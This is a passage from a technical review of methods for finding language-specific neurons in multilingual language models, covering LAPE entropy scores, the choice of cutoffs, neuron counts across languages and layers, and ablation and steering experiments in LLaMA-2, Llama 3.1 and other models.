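Tang and colleagues divide neurons into language-specific ones and the rest. Zhang and colleagues object that many neurons are highly active in several languages but not in all of them, and fit neither description well. They count the number of languages in which a neuron exceeds the threshold,

$$N_j = \sum_{k=1}^{l} \mathbb{I}(p_{j,k} > t)$$

and call the neuron language-specific if $N_j = 1$, language-related if $1 < N_j < l$, and general if $N_j = l$.

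This brings the word "specific" closer to its ordinary meaning, but the middle class is very broad. With the ten languages that Zhang and colleagues use, it includes neurons shared by French and Spanish as well as neurons shared by every language except Bengali.

Their adjusted score, the entropy minus $\lambda$ times the highest activation probability, is meant to balance a neuron's specificity against how much it contributes to the model's computation. In the earlier examples, a neuron active in all languages overtakes the mostly French one if $\lambda$ is above about 2.7. But $\lambda$ must be above about 1.65 for the mostly French neuron to rank ahead of an almost silent neuron with an entropy of 0.

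Zhang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ automatically, under the condition that no general neurons end up in the other two classes. This condition guards against values that are too high, but not against values that are too low. They do not report the resulting values. They also describe no separate activity filter before the ranking, so a rarely active neuron could be among the lowest 1% and have $N_j = 0$, which would put it in none of the three classes.

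They also measure activation on answers to maths problems instead of on Wikipedia articles, because they study mathematical reasoning. These answers contain digits and formulas that look the same in every language, which probably raises the number of neurons that appear general.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applies both methods to Llama 3.1 8B with seven languages. LAPE selects 4,587 neurons, or 1% of the model's neurons, while the stricter definition used by Zhang and colleagues selects 1,814.

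### How much the results depend on the cutoff

Tang and colleagues varied the share of neurons selected in LLaMA-2 70B from 0 to 10%. At each step, they set the French neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity (higher means worse prediction). As the share grew, perplexity rose strongly on French text and much less on text in most other languages, with Spanish an exception. They report similar results for the neurons of other languages.

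The damage to Spanish is unsurprising. French and Spanish are closely related, as Tang and colleagues point out, and the assignment rule also contributes, since the "French" neurons include those also labeled Spanish. A looser cutoff admits neurons with higher entropy, which are more likely to have several labels. The sweep does not compare neurons labeled only French with neurons labeled both French and Spanish, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

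The sweep shows that the general pattern, with French affected most, does not depend on one exact cutoff. It does not explain the choice of 1%, which Tang and colleagues do not identify as the point where the damage to French levels off or the damage to Spanish begins.

*Language Arithmetics* tested five cutoffs by how well the neurons each one selected could change the language of a model's answers. The experimenters asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages. They set the neurons of the question's language to zero and added the average activation of the target language to that language's neurons. A language classifier then checked the answers.

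With the lowest 1% of neurons, 42.3% of attempts produced an answer in the target language, and with 5% this rose to 55.4%. The second percent of neurons added 5.7 percentage points, while the fifth added only 0.8. When the experimenters replaced the target neurons' activations with fixed averages instead of adding to them, the success rate stopped improving at 3%. The best cutoff therefore depends on how the neurons are used. The test measured only the language of the answers, so it does not show whether larger interventions made them worse.

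The same work lists the number of neurons for each language at every cutoff, and these lists show a more serious problem. Even the order of the languages can change. Chinese has more neurons than Maltese at 1% in all four models, but fewer at 5%:

| Model | Chinese, lowest 1% | Maltese, lowest 1% | Chinese, lowest 5% | Maltese, lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 681 | 617 | 2,286 | 5,043 |
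| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 346 | 250 | 1,723 | 2,552 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 702 | 433 | 3,030 | 4,150 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 656 | 568 | 3,032 | 4,461 |

A likely reason is that Chinese shares few neurons with the other languages in the set, most of which use the Latin alphabet, so its neurons have very low entropy and are selected even with a strict cutoff. Maltese uses the Latin alphabet and probably shares more of its neurons, which are selected only with a looser cutoff. The claim that this model has more neurons for Chinese than for Maltese is true at some cutoff percentages and false at others, and nobody has justified the percentage used.

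Kargaran and colleagues varied the number of neurons they removed for each programming language. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing more neurons mostly widened the gap between the damage to the intended language and to others, although it stayed small for C# and Java. In CodeLlama 7B, the damage to the intended language was small throughout, and removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed other languages more than the intended one. A loose cutoff can therefore wrongly label neurons as specific to a language, and the point at which this happens differs between models.

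Zhang and colleagues also kept the cutoff fixed and repeated their selection with a second set of maths problems. The overlap with the first selection was 92.3% for language-related neurons and 80.7% for language-specific neurons. A lower figure is expected for language-specific neurons, because a neuron stops being specific as soon as a second language crosses the threshold. They take the overlap as evidence that the method is reliable with fixed settings. The result is reassuring, but both datasets contain maths problems, and news or fiction would be a harder test.

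### Cutoffs without a chance level

None of the studies compared here derives its cutoff from a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores expected if language made no difference. Repeatedly shuffling the documents' language labels and recomputing LAPE would produce one. The cutoff could then be a score that shuffled data almost never fall below.

A shuffling test would be very useful for rarely active units in small samples, because it would show how many low scores arise by chance. It would help much less with frequently active neurons in large samples. With 100 million tokens per language, the standard error of the difference between two activation probabilities near 50% is about 0.007 percentage points if tokens are independent. If a neuron were active on 50.0% of French tokens and 50.1% of Spanish tokens, the difference would be 14 standard errors. Tokens in the same document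 are not independent, so the real margin is smaller, but a shuffling test would probably still classify many neurons as language-specific.

The test only shows whether language affects a neuron at all, but researchers want to know whether the effect is large. A more informative comparison would use differences unrelated to language. For instance, one could split French text into seven topics, such as sport, law and medicine, and compute the same entropy across topics. If many neurons scored as low across topics as the selected neurons do across languages, the cutoff would be too loose.

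Tang and colleagues show that removing random neurons does not cause the same language-specific damage as removing the neurons LAPE selects. This supports LAPE's ranking, but it does not show which cutoff to use, because a ranking can be useful at cutoffs of 0.5%, 1% or 3%.

Held-out data could help in choosing a cutoff. One could select neurons on one body of text, try several cutoffs on a second, and confirm the best one on a third. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* comes closest to this procedure. It selects neurons on one sample of Wikipedia, but it uses a separate sample and a collection of translated sentences only to evaluate them, not to choose the cutoff. Its cutoff is also a percentile, here of the overlap between activation distributions, because typical overlap values differ between models.

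Its results also show why selectivity alone is not enough to choose a cutoff. The study defines selectivity as the average damage to the intended languages divided by the average damage to the others. Selectivity fell steadily as the percentile became looser, in both main models and on both test sets. Choosing the cutoff with the highest selectivity would therefore always mean choosing the smallest set of neurons tested, even if removing it hardly affected the model. The criterion would also have to require a minimum amount of damage to the intended language.

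### A share fixed in advance

A percentile cutoff fixes in advance the share of neurons that count as language-specific. If researchers select the lowest-scoring 1%, they will label 1% of neurons language-specific in every model, even one whose neurons are all nearly neutral between languages, as long as enough neurons pass the activity filter.

A 1% cutoff selects about 3,500 language-specific neurons in the smallest of the three LLaMA-2 models, about 5,500 in the middle one and about 23,000 in the largest. The count grows only because the larger models have more neurons in total, so it isn't evidence of whether they devote a greater or smaller share of their capacity to individual languages.

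The claim that a small subset of neurons is responsible for a model's ability in a language needs the same care. The subset is small because Tang and colleagues chose a cutoff of 1%. Their experiments can show that removing so few neurons does a lot of damage, but not that the model has only this many language-specific neurons.

Because the total number of selected neurons is fixed, a language's count also depends on which other languages are in the test set. If a researcher adds a language with many very specific neurons, they take up part of the 1% and displace neurons of other languages that were just below the cutoff. The count for French can therefore fall even though the model responds to French text exactly as before.

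With a fixed share, researchers can still compare which layers the selected neurons lie in and how many languages they belong to. Tang and colleagues conclude from comparing models that neurons in larger models tend to specialize in a single language, but their counts for LLaMA-2 do not support this. Dividing the total count across languages by 1% of the model's neurons gives an average of 1.43 languages per selected neuron in the 7B model, 1.49 in the 13B model and 1.51 in the 70B model. These differences are small, but they point towards more sharing in larger models. An average can hide a change in the mix of single-language and shared neurons, and the damage from removing neurons may follow a different pattern from the labels, but the claim still needs better evidence than these counts.

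An absolute threshold would let the share of language-specific neurons vary between models. For instance, a neuron could count as language-specific if its LAPE is below 0.7 and its highest activation probability is above 0.5. If 0.4% of neurons met these conditions in one model and 2% in another, the percentile method could not detect that difference. The comparison would require both models to process the same languages, because the range of LAPE depends on the number of languages.

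The share of activation probabilities above a fixed threshold can vary between models. The 95th percentile is 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B, and Kargaran and colleagues report 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. The first figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because it comes from natural languages and they come mostly from computer code. The other two come from the same texts, yet a threshold of 0.531 would select 5% of the activation probabilities in CodeLlama and more than 5% in Llama 3.1. All three models use the Swish activation function. Models with another function, such as ReLU or GELU, could differ more, because training may lead to a different typical share of positive values.

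A fixed entropy cutoff has a similar weakness. A neuron that is active on 45% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages has a LAPE of 1.39. If it were active 40 percentage points more often in every language, the gap between French and the others would be unchanged, but its LAPE would be 1.91, close to the maximum of 1.95. A model whose neurons are generally more active would therefore seem to have fewer language-specific ones.

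Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reporting results for more than one cutoff. For each model, they could plot the share of neurons below each LAPE value, using the same languages and texts, and repeat the plot for a few activity filters. If one model had a larger share of low-entropy neurons across the whole range, the conclusion would not depend on a particular cutoff. Any study that has computed LAPE already has the data for this plot. More simply, researchers could report the LAPE value at which the lowest 1% ends, as Tang and colleagues report the activation probability at their 95th percentile. If that value were 0.6 in one model and 0.9 in another, the first would have a larger share of neurons with very low entropy, even though 1% of neurons would be labeled "language-specific" in both.

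## Counts of language-specific neurons in text corpora

When researchers select a fixed percentage of neurons, the total count provides no information about the model, but the distribution of those neurons across languages and layers might. Researchers have compared how many of the selected neurons are assigned to each language, which layers they are in, and which languages share them. These comparisons are observational, using the model's activations on ordinary text without changing them.

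### LLaMA-2 and BLOOM

Tang and colleagues published the counts below for four models, based on their Wikipedia texts. They give totals by language only for the 70B model, so the other models' columns are sums over their layer-by-layer tables. A neuron that belongs to two languages is counted in both rows, so each column adds up to the number of labels rather than the number of distinct neurons. The table also gives each language's share of the training data.

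| Language | Share of LLaMA-2 training data | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B | Share of BLOOM training data | BLOOM 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 95 | 161 | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| French | 0.16% | 1,022 | 1,583 | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 583 | 1,168 | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 838 | 1,255 | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 582 | 1,435 | 5,216 | 0% | not tested |
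| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 836 | 1,252 | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 1,068 | 1,384 | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |
| All labels | | 5,024 | 8,238 | 34,527 | | 6,070 |
| Labels per selected neuron | | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.51 | | 1.23 |

Tang and colleagues describe the distribution of language-specific neurons in the 70B model as relatively even, except for English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) restates this as an equal number for every language but English. Even the original, weaker claim holds only for the largest model. In the 7B model, Indonesian has almost twice as many neurons as Japanese. In BLOOM, Indonesian has five times as many as Vietnamese and nearly half of all labels.

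The averages in the last row do not support the claim that neurons in larger models tend to specialize in one language, but they do not quite refute it. If no neuron had more than two labels, 43% of the selected neurons would be shared in the 7B model and 51% in the 70B model. If every shared neuron had three labels, the figures would be 21% and 25%. The larger model could still have the higher proportion of single-language neurons, but only if its shared neurons belonged to more languages each. A count of neurons with one, two and three labels would show which model has the higher proportion.

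### Which layers the neurons are in

In LLaMA-2 70B, the table from Tang and colleagues shows labels concentrated in three groups of layers. The first two of the 80 layers have 22% of the labels, layers 48 to 76 have about 45%, with a peak around layer 60, and the last four have 19%. The second layer alone has 6,884 labels, a fifth of the total. Tang and colleagues describe the distribution as a skewed "U", with concentrations at the bottom and the top, which leaves out the concentration in layers 48 to 76.

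The distribution across layers also differs by language, which a single curve for all "language-specific neurons" hides. French, Spanish and Indonesian dominate around layer 60, with 163 to 208 labels each in that layer, compared with 59 for Chinese and 54 for Japanese. In the last layer, Chinese has 484 and Japanese 438, while French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian have around 200 each. The same reversal occurs in the two smaller LLaMA-2 models.

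Tang and colleagues explain the U shape by proposing that the bottom layers convert text in any language into a common representation, and the top layers convert it back into the words of one language. To support this, they gave the model the same questions in several languages and compared the resulting vectors. The similarity between translations rose quickly in the first layers and then declined towards the end, roughly the opposite of the pattern in the neuron counts.

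BLOOM does not fit this account well. Only 74 of its 6,070 labels are in the first 20 of its 30 layers, and 89% are in the last five. BLOOM presumably also has to convert different languages into a shared representation, but it has few low-entropy neurons near the input.

In most newer models, as in BLOOM, language-specific neurons are concentrated in the upper layers. *Language Arithmetics* finds few in the first half of Llama 3.1 8B and a strong concentration in layers 17 to 28, with similar patterns in Mistral-Nemo and Aya Expanse. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a concentration in the upper layers across four models. Zhang and colleagues, however, still find an early peak in a 7B Mistral model trained on maths problems. These models differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture, so the counts cannot show which of these differences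 affects where the neurons occur.

The selection procedure may also shape the profile. The activity filter applies one threshold to the whole model, although some layers are much more active than others. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 38% of gate values in Llama 3.1 8B are positive in the first layer, 16% in the least active middle layer and 48% in the last. Activity therefore also follows a U shape, and neurons at both ends of the model should pass the filter more easily. These differences in activity cannot fully explain the profile, because the count in *Language Arithmetics* peaks in layers 27 and 28, where only about 30% of values are positive. Setting a separate threshold for each layer would show how much of the profile remains.

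### Scripts and related languages

*Language Arithmetics* extends the counts to 21 languages, using 500 MB per language from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of mostly web text. Among the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, Llama 3.1 8B has 1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but 284 for German and 269 for French. The paper concludes that languages with non-Latin scripts have more specialized neurons, and suggests that complex writing systems require them.

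Its tables support the first part of this conclusion in all four models at 1%, but not at 5%. The table below compares the median count for the seven languages with non-Latin scripts to the median for the fourteen that use the Latin alphabet.

| Model | Non-Latin, lowest 1% | Latin, lowest 1% | Non-Latin, lowest 5% | Latin, lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 638 | 371 | 2,286 | 2,712 |
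| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 335 | 166 | 1,443 | 1,555 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 597 | 279 | 2,110 | 1,831 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 549 | 330 | 2,091 | 1,963 |

Only a narrower claim holds, that languages with non-Latin scripts have more neurons with *very* low entropy. This is probably because, as suggested earlier for Chinese and Maltese, they have fewer close neighbours among the 21 languages, whereas French has Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

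A second set of counts for Llama 3.1 8B supports this. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied LAPE to the same model with a 1% cutoff, but with only the seven languages of Tang and colleagues. French has 822 neurons with seven languages and 269 with the larger language set. Spanish drops from 619 to 298 and Japanese from 871 to 638, while Chinese hardly changes, from 715 to 681. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is not controlled. They also seem to have assigned neurons differently. The seven counts add up to exactly 1% of the model's neurons, so each neuron must have only one label, whereas *Language Arithmetics* allows several. Allowing several labels can only raise a count, which makes the drop for French more striking.

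The evidence for overlap between related languages is stronger. In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, which is 69% of the Swedish neurons and 67% of the Danish ones. *Language Arithmetics* gives slightly higher percentages, which do not match its counts. Two sets of the same sizes drawn at random from the selected 1% would share about 39 neurons. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250.

The cause of the overlap is harder to determine because most of the related languages in the set also share an alphabet and many words. Related languages with different scripts, such as Polish and Russian or Maltese and Arabic, help separate the effect of family from that of script. *Language Arithmetics* reports minimal overlap between languages with and without the Latin script, so family relationship alone does not seem to cause much overlap. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic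 Structure* reaches a similar conclusion, judging by its title.

Unrelated languages can also share neurons. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied the three-class method of Zhang and colleagues to Llama 3.1 8B, it found 268 neurons shared by only Indonesian and Vietnamese, which are from different families but both use the Latin alphabet. French and Spanish shared 467, and Chinese and Japanese shared 407. Under the study's own distribution-based method, Chinese and Japanese shared the most neurons (232), followed by French and Spanish (129), while Indonesian and Vietnamese shared only 26. The ranking of language pairs by shared neurons therefore also depends on the method.

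### Why English has so few

English has the fewest LAPE neurons in every model discussed so far for which counts by language are available. In the newest counts, English has 61 in Llama 3.1 8B, 45 in SmolLM3 3B and 90 in Qwen3 4B, while the next-lowest languages have 442, 431 and 241. Loosening the cutoff from 1% to 5% in *Language Arithmetics* multiplies the German count in Llama 3.1 by seven but raises the English count only from 61 to 151, so the low English count is not due to a large group of neurons just missing the 1% cutoff.

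Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it is the dominant language of LLaMA-2. To test for dominance, they shifted each language's sentence vectors by the average difference between that language and a target language, then measured how similar the vectors of translated sentences became. In LLaMA-2, similarity was clearly highest with English as the target. In the largest BLOOM model, similarity was high for several target languages, including English and Chinese. This is decent evidence that LLaMA-2's representations of other languages are arranged around English, but it does not show that a central language needs fewer neurons.

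The training shares partly fit the idea that languages with more training data have fewer language-specific neurons. English makes up 90% of LLaMA-2's training data and has about 2% of the labels, while in BLOOM it makes up 34% and has 7%. BLOOM's counts also rise as the training share falls, from English through Chinese, French and Spanish to Indonesian, except for Vietnamese. In LLaMA-2 70B, though, French and Indonesian have almost the same count, even though the training data contained five times as much French.

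If dominance causes the shortage of specific neurons, the shortage should move when another language becomes dominant. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports something like this for Chinese Llama, a bilingual model that reasons mainly in Chinese and in which language-specific neurons are notably absent. But the paper uses its own detection method, which finds many English-specific neurons in Mistral and Vicuna. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applies LAPE to ParsBERT, a model built for Persian, and finds few or no neurons specific to English, French, German or Turkish. This is a counterexample, because English ranks near the bottom even though it is not the model's dominant language.

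Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that English may have plenty of neurons, but that the method classifies them as general because so many other languages use them too. In their Mistral model, English has 46 language-specific neurons, while the other nine languages average 613. For neurons shared by some but not all languages, English has 603 and the others average 2,006. The gap shrinks from a factor of 13 for language-specific neurons to a factor of 3 for shared ones, as expected under this explanation.

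One cause of such sharing could be the English names, titles and quotations that appear in web pages and encyclopedia articles in any language. The French neuron from the earlier example, active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language, scores 0.75. An English neuron active on 60% of English tokens, but on 5% of tokens in each other language because of stray English words, would score 1.23. Removing English passages from the other texts and recomputing LAPE would test this explanation. A simpler check is to skip the entropy cutoff and count all neurons whose activation probability for English exceeds the threshold. If English has as many of these neurons as French, the entropy cutoff causes the shortage of English-specific neurons.

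LAPE also misses the kind of English neuron described earlier, whose average value on English text is negative. The distribution-based method finds 188 single-language neurons for English in Llama 3.1 8B, three times as many as LAPE, and most are of this kind. The 188 neurons average 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages, so many of them are closer to detectors of non-English text. The French neurons show the opposite pattern, averaging 1.13 on French and about zero on other languages.

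With this method, Chinese replaces English as the language with the fewest single-language neurons. It has 27, because 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese are also associated with other languages, mainly Japanese. English still has far fewer than French (780) or Indonesian (915), so there may be a real difference between English and these languages.

These findings are compatible with the dominance explanation. A model trained mostly on English might represent it as the default and have neurons that are active for other languages but switch off for English. But the counts do not support the stronger claim that a model needs few neurons to process English, because they leave out both these neurons and general ones.

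### Many neurons, little ability

In *Language Arithmetics*, the model tends to do worse in languages with more language-specific neurons, which suggests that a high count is not a sign that the model has devoted more capacity to a language or handles it better. On a multiple-choice reading test where guessing gives 25%, Llama 3.1 8B scores 31.6% in Tibetan, which has the most neurons, and 84.7% in English, which has the fewest. With the 5% cutoff, the three languages with the most neurons are Tibetan, Maltese and Afrikaans, which are all among the four lowest-scoring languages.

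Unusual input could produce this pattern even if the model has almost no skill in the language. If a model's vocabulary covers a script poorly, the tokenizer splits the text into small fragments that rarely occur in other languages. A neuron that responds to these fragments is active on much of the text in that language and on little else, so LAPE ranks it as highly specific.

ParsBERT, a Persian model, is probably an extreme case. In almost all of its layers, Japanese has the most language-specific neurons. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* interprets this as the model allocating many specialized neurons to Japanese. But because ParsBERT was built for Persian, it seems more likely that these neurons respond to text the model cannot interpret.

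## Ablation tests of neurons selected by entropy

Activation counts show which neurons are active on a language, but not whether the model's predictions depend on them. To test this, researchers switch off the neurons labeled for one language, run the model on text in every language, and record how much worse its predictions become. Repeating this for each language gives a square table, with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each language of text. If the labels are right, most of the damage should lie on the diagonal, where the neurons and the text belong to the same language.

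Low damage off the diagonal is weaker evidence than large damage on it, because the selection almost guarantees low off-diagonal damage. A neuron with an open gate on 60% of French tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens contributes little on Chinese text, so setting it to zero can do little harm there. Large damage on the diagonal shows that the rest of the model relies on these neurons when it processes French.

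### Perplexity and answer quality

Tang and colleagues ran this test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They set 1% of its neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all of it too recent to be in the training data. They compared five ways of choosing what to switch off:

- LAPE.
- Activation probability alone, which selects neurons active on more than 95% of a language's tokens.
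- The entropy of average activation values, instead of activation probabilities.
- Parameter change. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language and looked for parameters that changed little in one or two languages but a lot in the others.
- Random choice.

Only LAPE produced a clear diagonal, meaning that switching off a language's neurons mainly damaged performance in that language. When neurons were selected by the entropy of their average activation values, switching off the Indonesian neurons also damaged performance in Spanish. The remaining methods showed no clear language pattern. LAPE also produced a diagonal in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

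Random neurons are a weak baseline because most are much less active than neurons that pass the activity filter. The 95% rule partly controls for activity by selecting very active neurons, and its failure suggests that activity alone does not explain LAPE's result. A closer control would use neurons from the same layers that are just as active on French but have higher entropy.

Changes in perplexity are also hard to compare between languages. Rises from 5 to 10 and from 20 to 40 both double the perplexity, but the second is four times as large in absolute terms. Later studies often instead report the increase in negative log-likelihood (the logarithm of perplexity), which is 0.69 in both cases.

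Tang and colleagues also had the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Each row of the table is a question language, and each column is a set of neurons switched off.

| Question language | None | Random | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
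| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 3.21 | 3.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | 2.84 | 3.37 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | 1.84 |

Each language scores lowest when its own neurons are switched off, but the damage is much less selective than the perplexity results suggest. On average, switching off a language's neurons lowers its own score by 1.39 points and the scores of the other languages by 0.63, while switching off random neurons makes almost no difference. For three of the six languages, switching off the language's own neurons harms another language more. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowers the French score more than the Spanish one, and switching off the Japanese neurons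 lowers the Chinese score more than the Japanese one, as one might expect, since these pairs share neurons. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowers the French and Spanish scores by about a point each, slightly more than the Vietnamese score, which is harder to explain.

Some of the lost quality may come from answers in the wrong language or script. With its Chinese neurons turned off, the model answered a question written in Simplified Chinese using a mixture of Traditional characters and English. The opposite intervention is consistent with this explanation. When Tang and colleagues raised the neurons of the question's language to their average activation, the share of answers in that language rose from 70% to 96%, averaged over the six languages. Quality scores improved in five of the six, mostly by small amounts.

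### Little help with cross-lingual transfer

If a model's ability in a language depends on these neurons, strengthening them might help the model apply skills learned in English to that language. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. They trained both models on English examples of two tasks, then tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. During testing, the researchers replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values, such as their average or 90th-percentile activation on Wikipedia text in that language.

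Changing neuron activations did not reliably improve task performance. With LAPE neurons, XNLI accuracy never rose by more than half a percentage point. Some XQuAD scores improved, but others fell sharply. Setting the Chinese neurons of Llama 3.1 to their average activation on Chinese text reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%.

Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons and the attention layers also brought no improvement. Updating random neurons instead of the language-specific ones worked about as well. This is a weak test because the attention layers probably learned most of what the task required.

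These results make it less likely that LAPE neurons can be used to transfer skills between languages, which Tang and colleagues name as a goal for future work. The results are still consistent with the claim that the model uses these neurons to process a language, because strengthening a necessary component does not help if it is not a bottleneck.

Mondal and colleagues also cast doubt on whether the neurons are necessary. Zeroing them raised perplexity, but they argue that it does not harm performance on tasks. Their results support this for XNLI, where accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, but not for XQuAD. Zeroing LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 reduced the share of exact answers from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese, and the losses in Mistral Nemo were larger. Choosing among XNLI's three labels may depend less on the details of a language than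 finding the right words in a passage, as XQuAD requires. Only the neurons selected by their 90th-percentile method could be zeroed with little effect on either task.

Later steering experiments reach similar results, though the papers describe them more favourably. Rahmanisa and colleagues raised LAPE neurons to their highest average activation on any sentence in the language. They report gains of up to 10% for some languages, but the average change in accuracy was between −0.8 and +1.3 points for every combination of model and task. Amplifying the neurons of a different language usually lowered accuracy, by up to 7.2 points on average. *Language Arithmetics* reports modest improvements or no change on most tasks, and increases of up to 10% in translation scores. These results are consistent with the neurons mainly influencing which language the model uses.

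### Ranking neurons by their relevance to the output

A neuron can be active on Vietnamese text without affecting the model's predictions. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore ranks neurons by their contribution to the output. It passes the model's output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the parts that produced it, so the total stays the same. This gives every neuron a relevance value $R$ for each text.

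They then compute the kurtosis of these values over all texts in a language:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

with $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values are close together and a few are extreme. After rescaling within each layer, they select neurons with high kurtosis for the target language and low kurtosis for the others.

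Kurtosis is an odd measure of necessity. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 on some Vietnamese texts and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value, when it is relevant to half of the texts, and 98 when it is relevant to only 1% of them. Multiplying all relevance values by a constant also leaves kurtosis unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the overall size of a neuron's contribution, just as LAPE doesn't depend on the overall activation rate.

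Le and Li compared their method with LAPE and random selection in LLaMA-2 7B. They set the selected neurons to zero and gave the model a different multiple-choice test for each language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| English, CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
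| English, random | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Chinese, LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Chinese, random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Vietnamese, random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

CRANE finds neurons that matter much more for these tests, but they are only weakly specific to one language. Ablating its Vietnamese neurons lowers scores by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English. Ablating its Chinese neurons lowers Vietnamese scores the most, and it lowers Chinese scores less than ablating random neurons does.

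Le and Li nevertheless say that their method, CRANE, consistently scores higher than both alternatives. Their score, LangSpec-F1, is the harmonic mean of two quantities. The first is the damage to the target language divided by the sum of that damage and the largest damage to any other language. The second is the damage to the target language as a share of its original performance. The claim is false for Chinese, where CRANE scores 0.08 and random neurons score 0.15. The score also rewards indiscriminate damage. If all languages started at the same level and an intervention reduced them all to zero, the two quantities would be 0.5 and 1, and the score would be 0.67, which is higher than CRANE's best result of 0.53.

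The LAPE rows are a more serious challenge to the earlier findings. Switching off LAPE neurons barely changes any of the test scores, and does less harm than switching off random ones. One explanation is that knowledge tests depend mostly on neurons that many languages share, which LAPE leaves out. Le and Li do not report how many neurons they switched off, so their results are hard to compare with other studies. They also asked the model open-ended questions, as Tang and colleagues did, and its Chinese answers scored slightly higher without the LAPE neurons (2.67 instead of 2.37). The small model's answers were already poor and had little room to get worse, but the large drop in the 70B model does not extend to every LLaMA-2 model.

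### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, a preprint from September 2026, goes back to activations but keeps the magnitudes and signs that LAPE discards. For each neuron, it builds a histogram of gate values in every language from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It then measures how much the histograms of each pair of languages overlap:

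$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\,p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here $p^k(v)$ is the density of the neuron's activation values in language $k$. The overlap coefficient is the area under the lower of the two density curves at each point. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

Next, the method splits the seven languages into two groups, which can be done in 63 ways. For each split, it finds the two languages from opposite groups that overlap most, and it chooses the split where this overlap is smallest. It then assigns the neuron to the languages in the smaller group.

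This method splits the languages into two groups for every neuron, even if the neuron's distributions are all nearly the same, so the study sets a selection threshold at the lowest 1% of overlap coefficients in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this means a neuron is selected only if no language in one group shares more than 40% of its distribution with a language in the other. The method selects 3,626 neurons, of which 2,972 are specific to one language and 654 to two or three. Using anywhere from 50 to 800 histogram bins selects almost the same neurons.

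This method labels a neuron with the language on which its activation differs from the rest, even if the neuron is more active on other languages. For example, a neuron that is positive in six languages and negative in English counts as an English neuron.

The study ablates a neuron by replacing its activation with its average over the other languages instead of with zero. It measures damage as the increase in negative log-likelihood on separate Wikipedia text and on a collection of translated sentences. On Wikipedia, the average damage per neuron to the target language is 4.9 times as large for the study's neurons as for LAPE's 4,587 neurons, and 3.1 times as large as for the 1,814 neurons selected with Zhang and colleagues' score.

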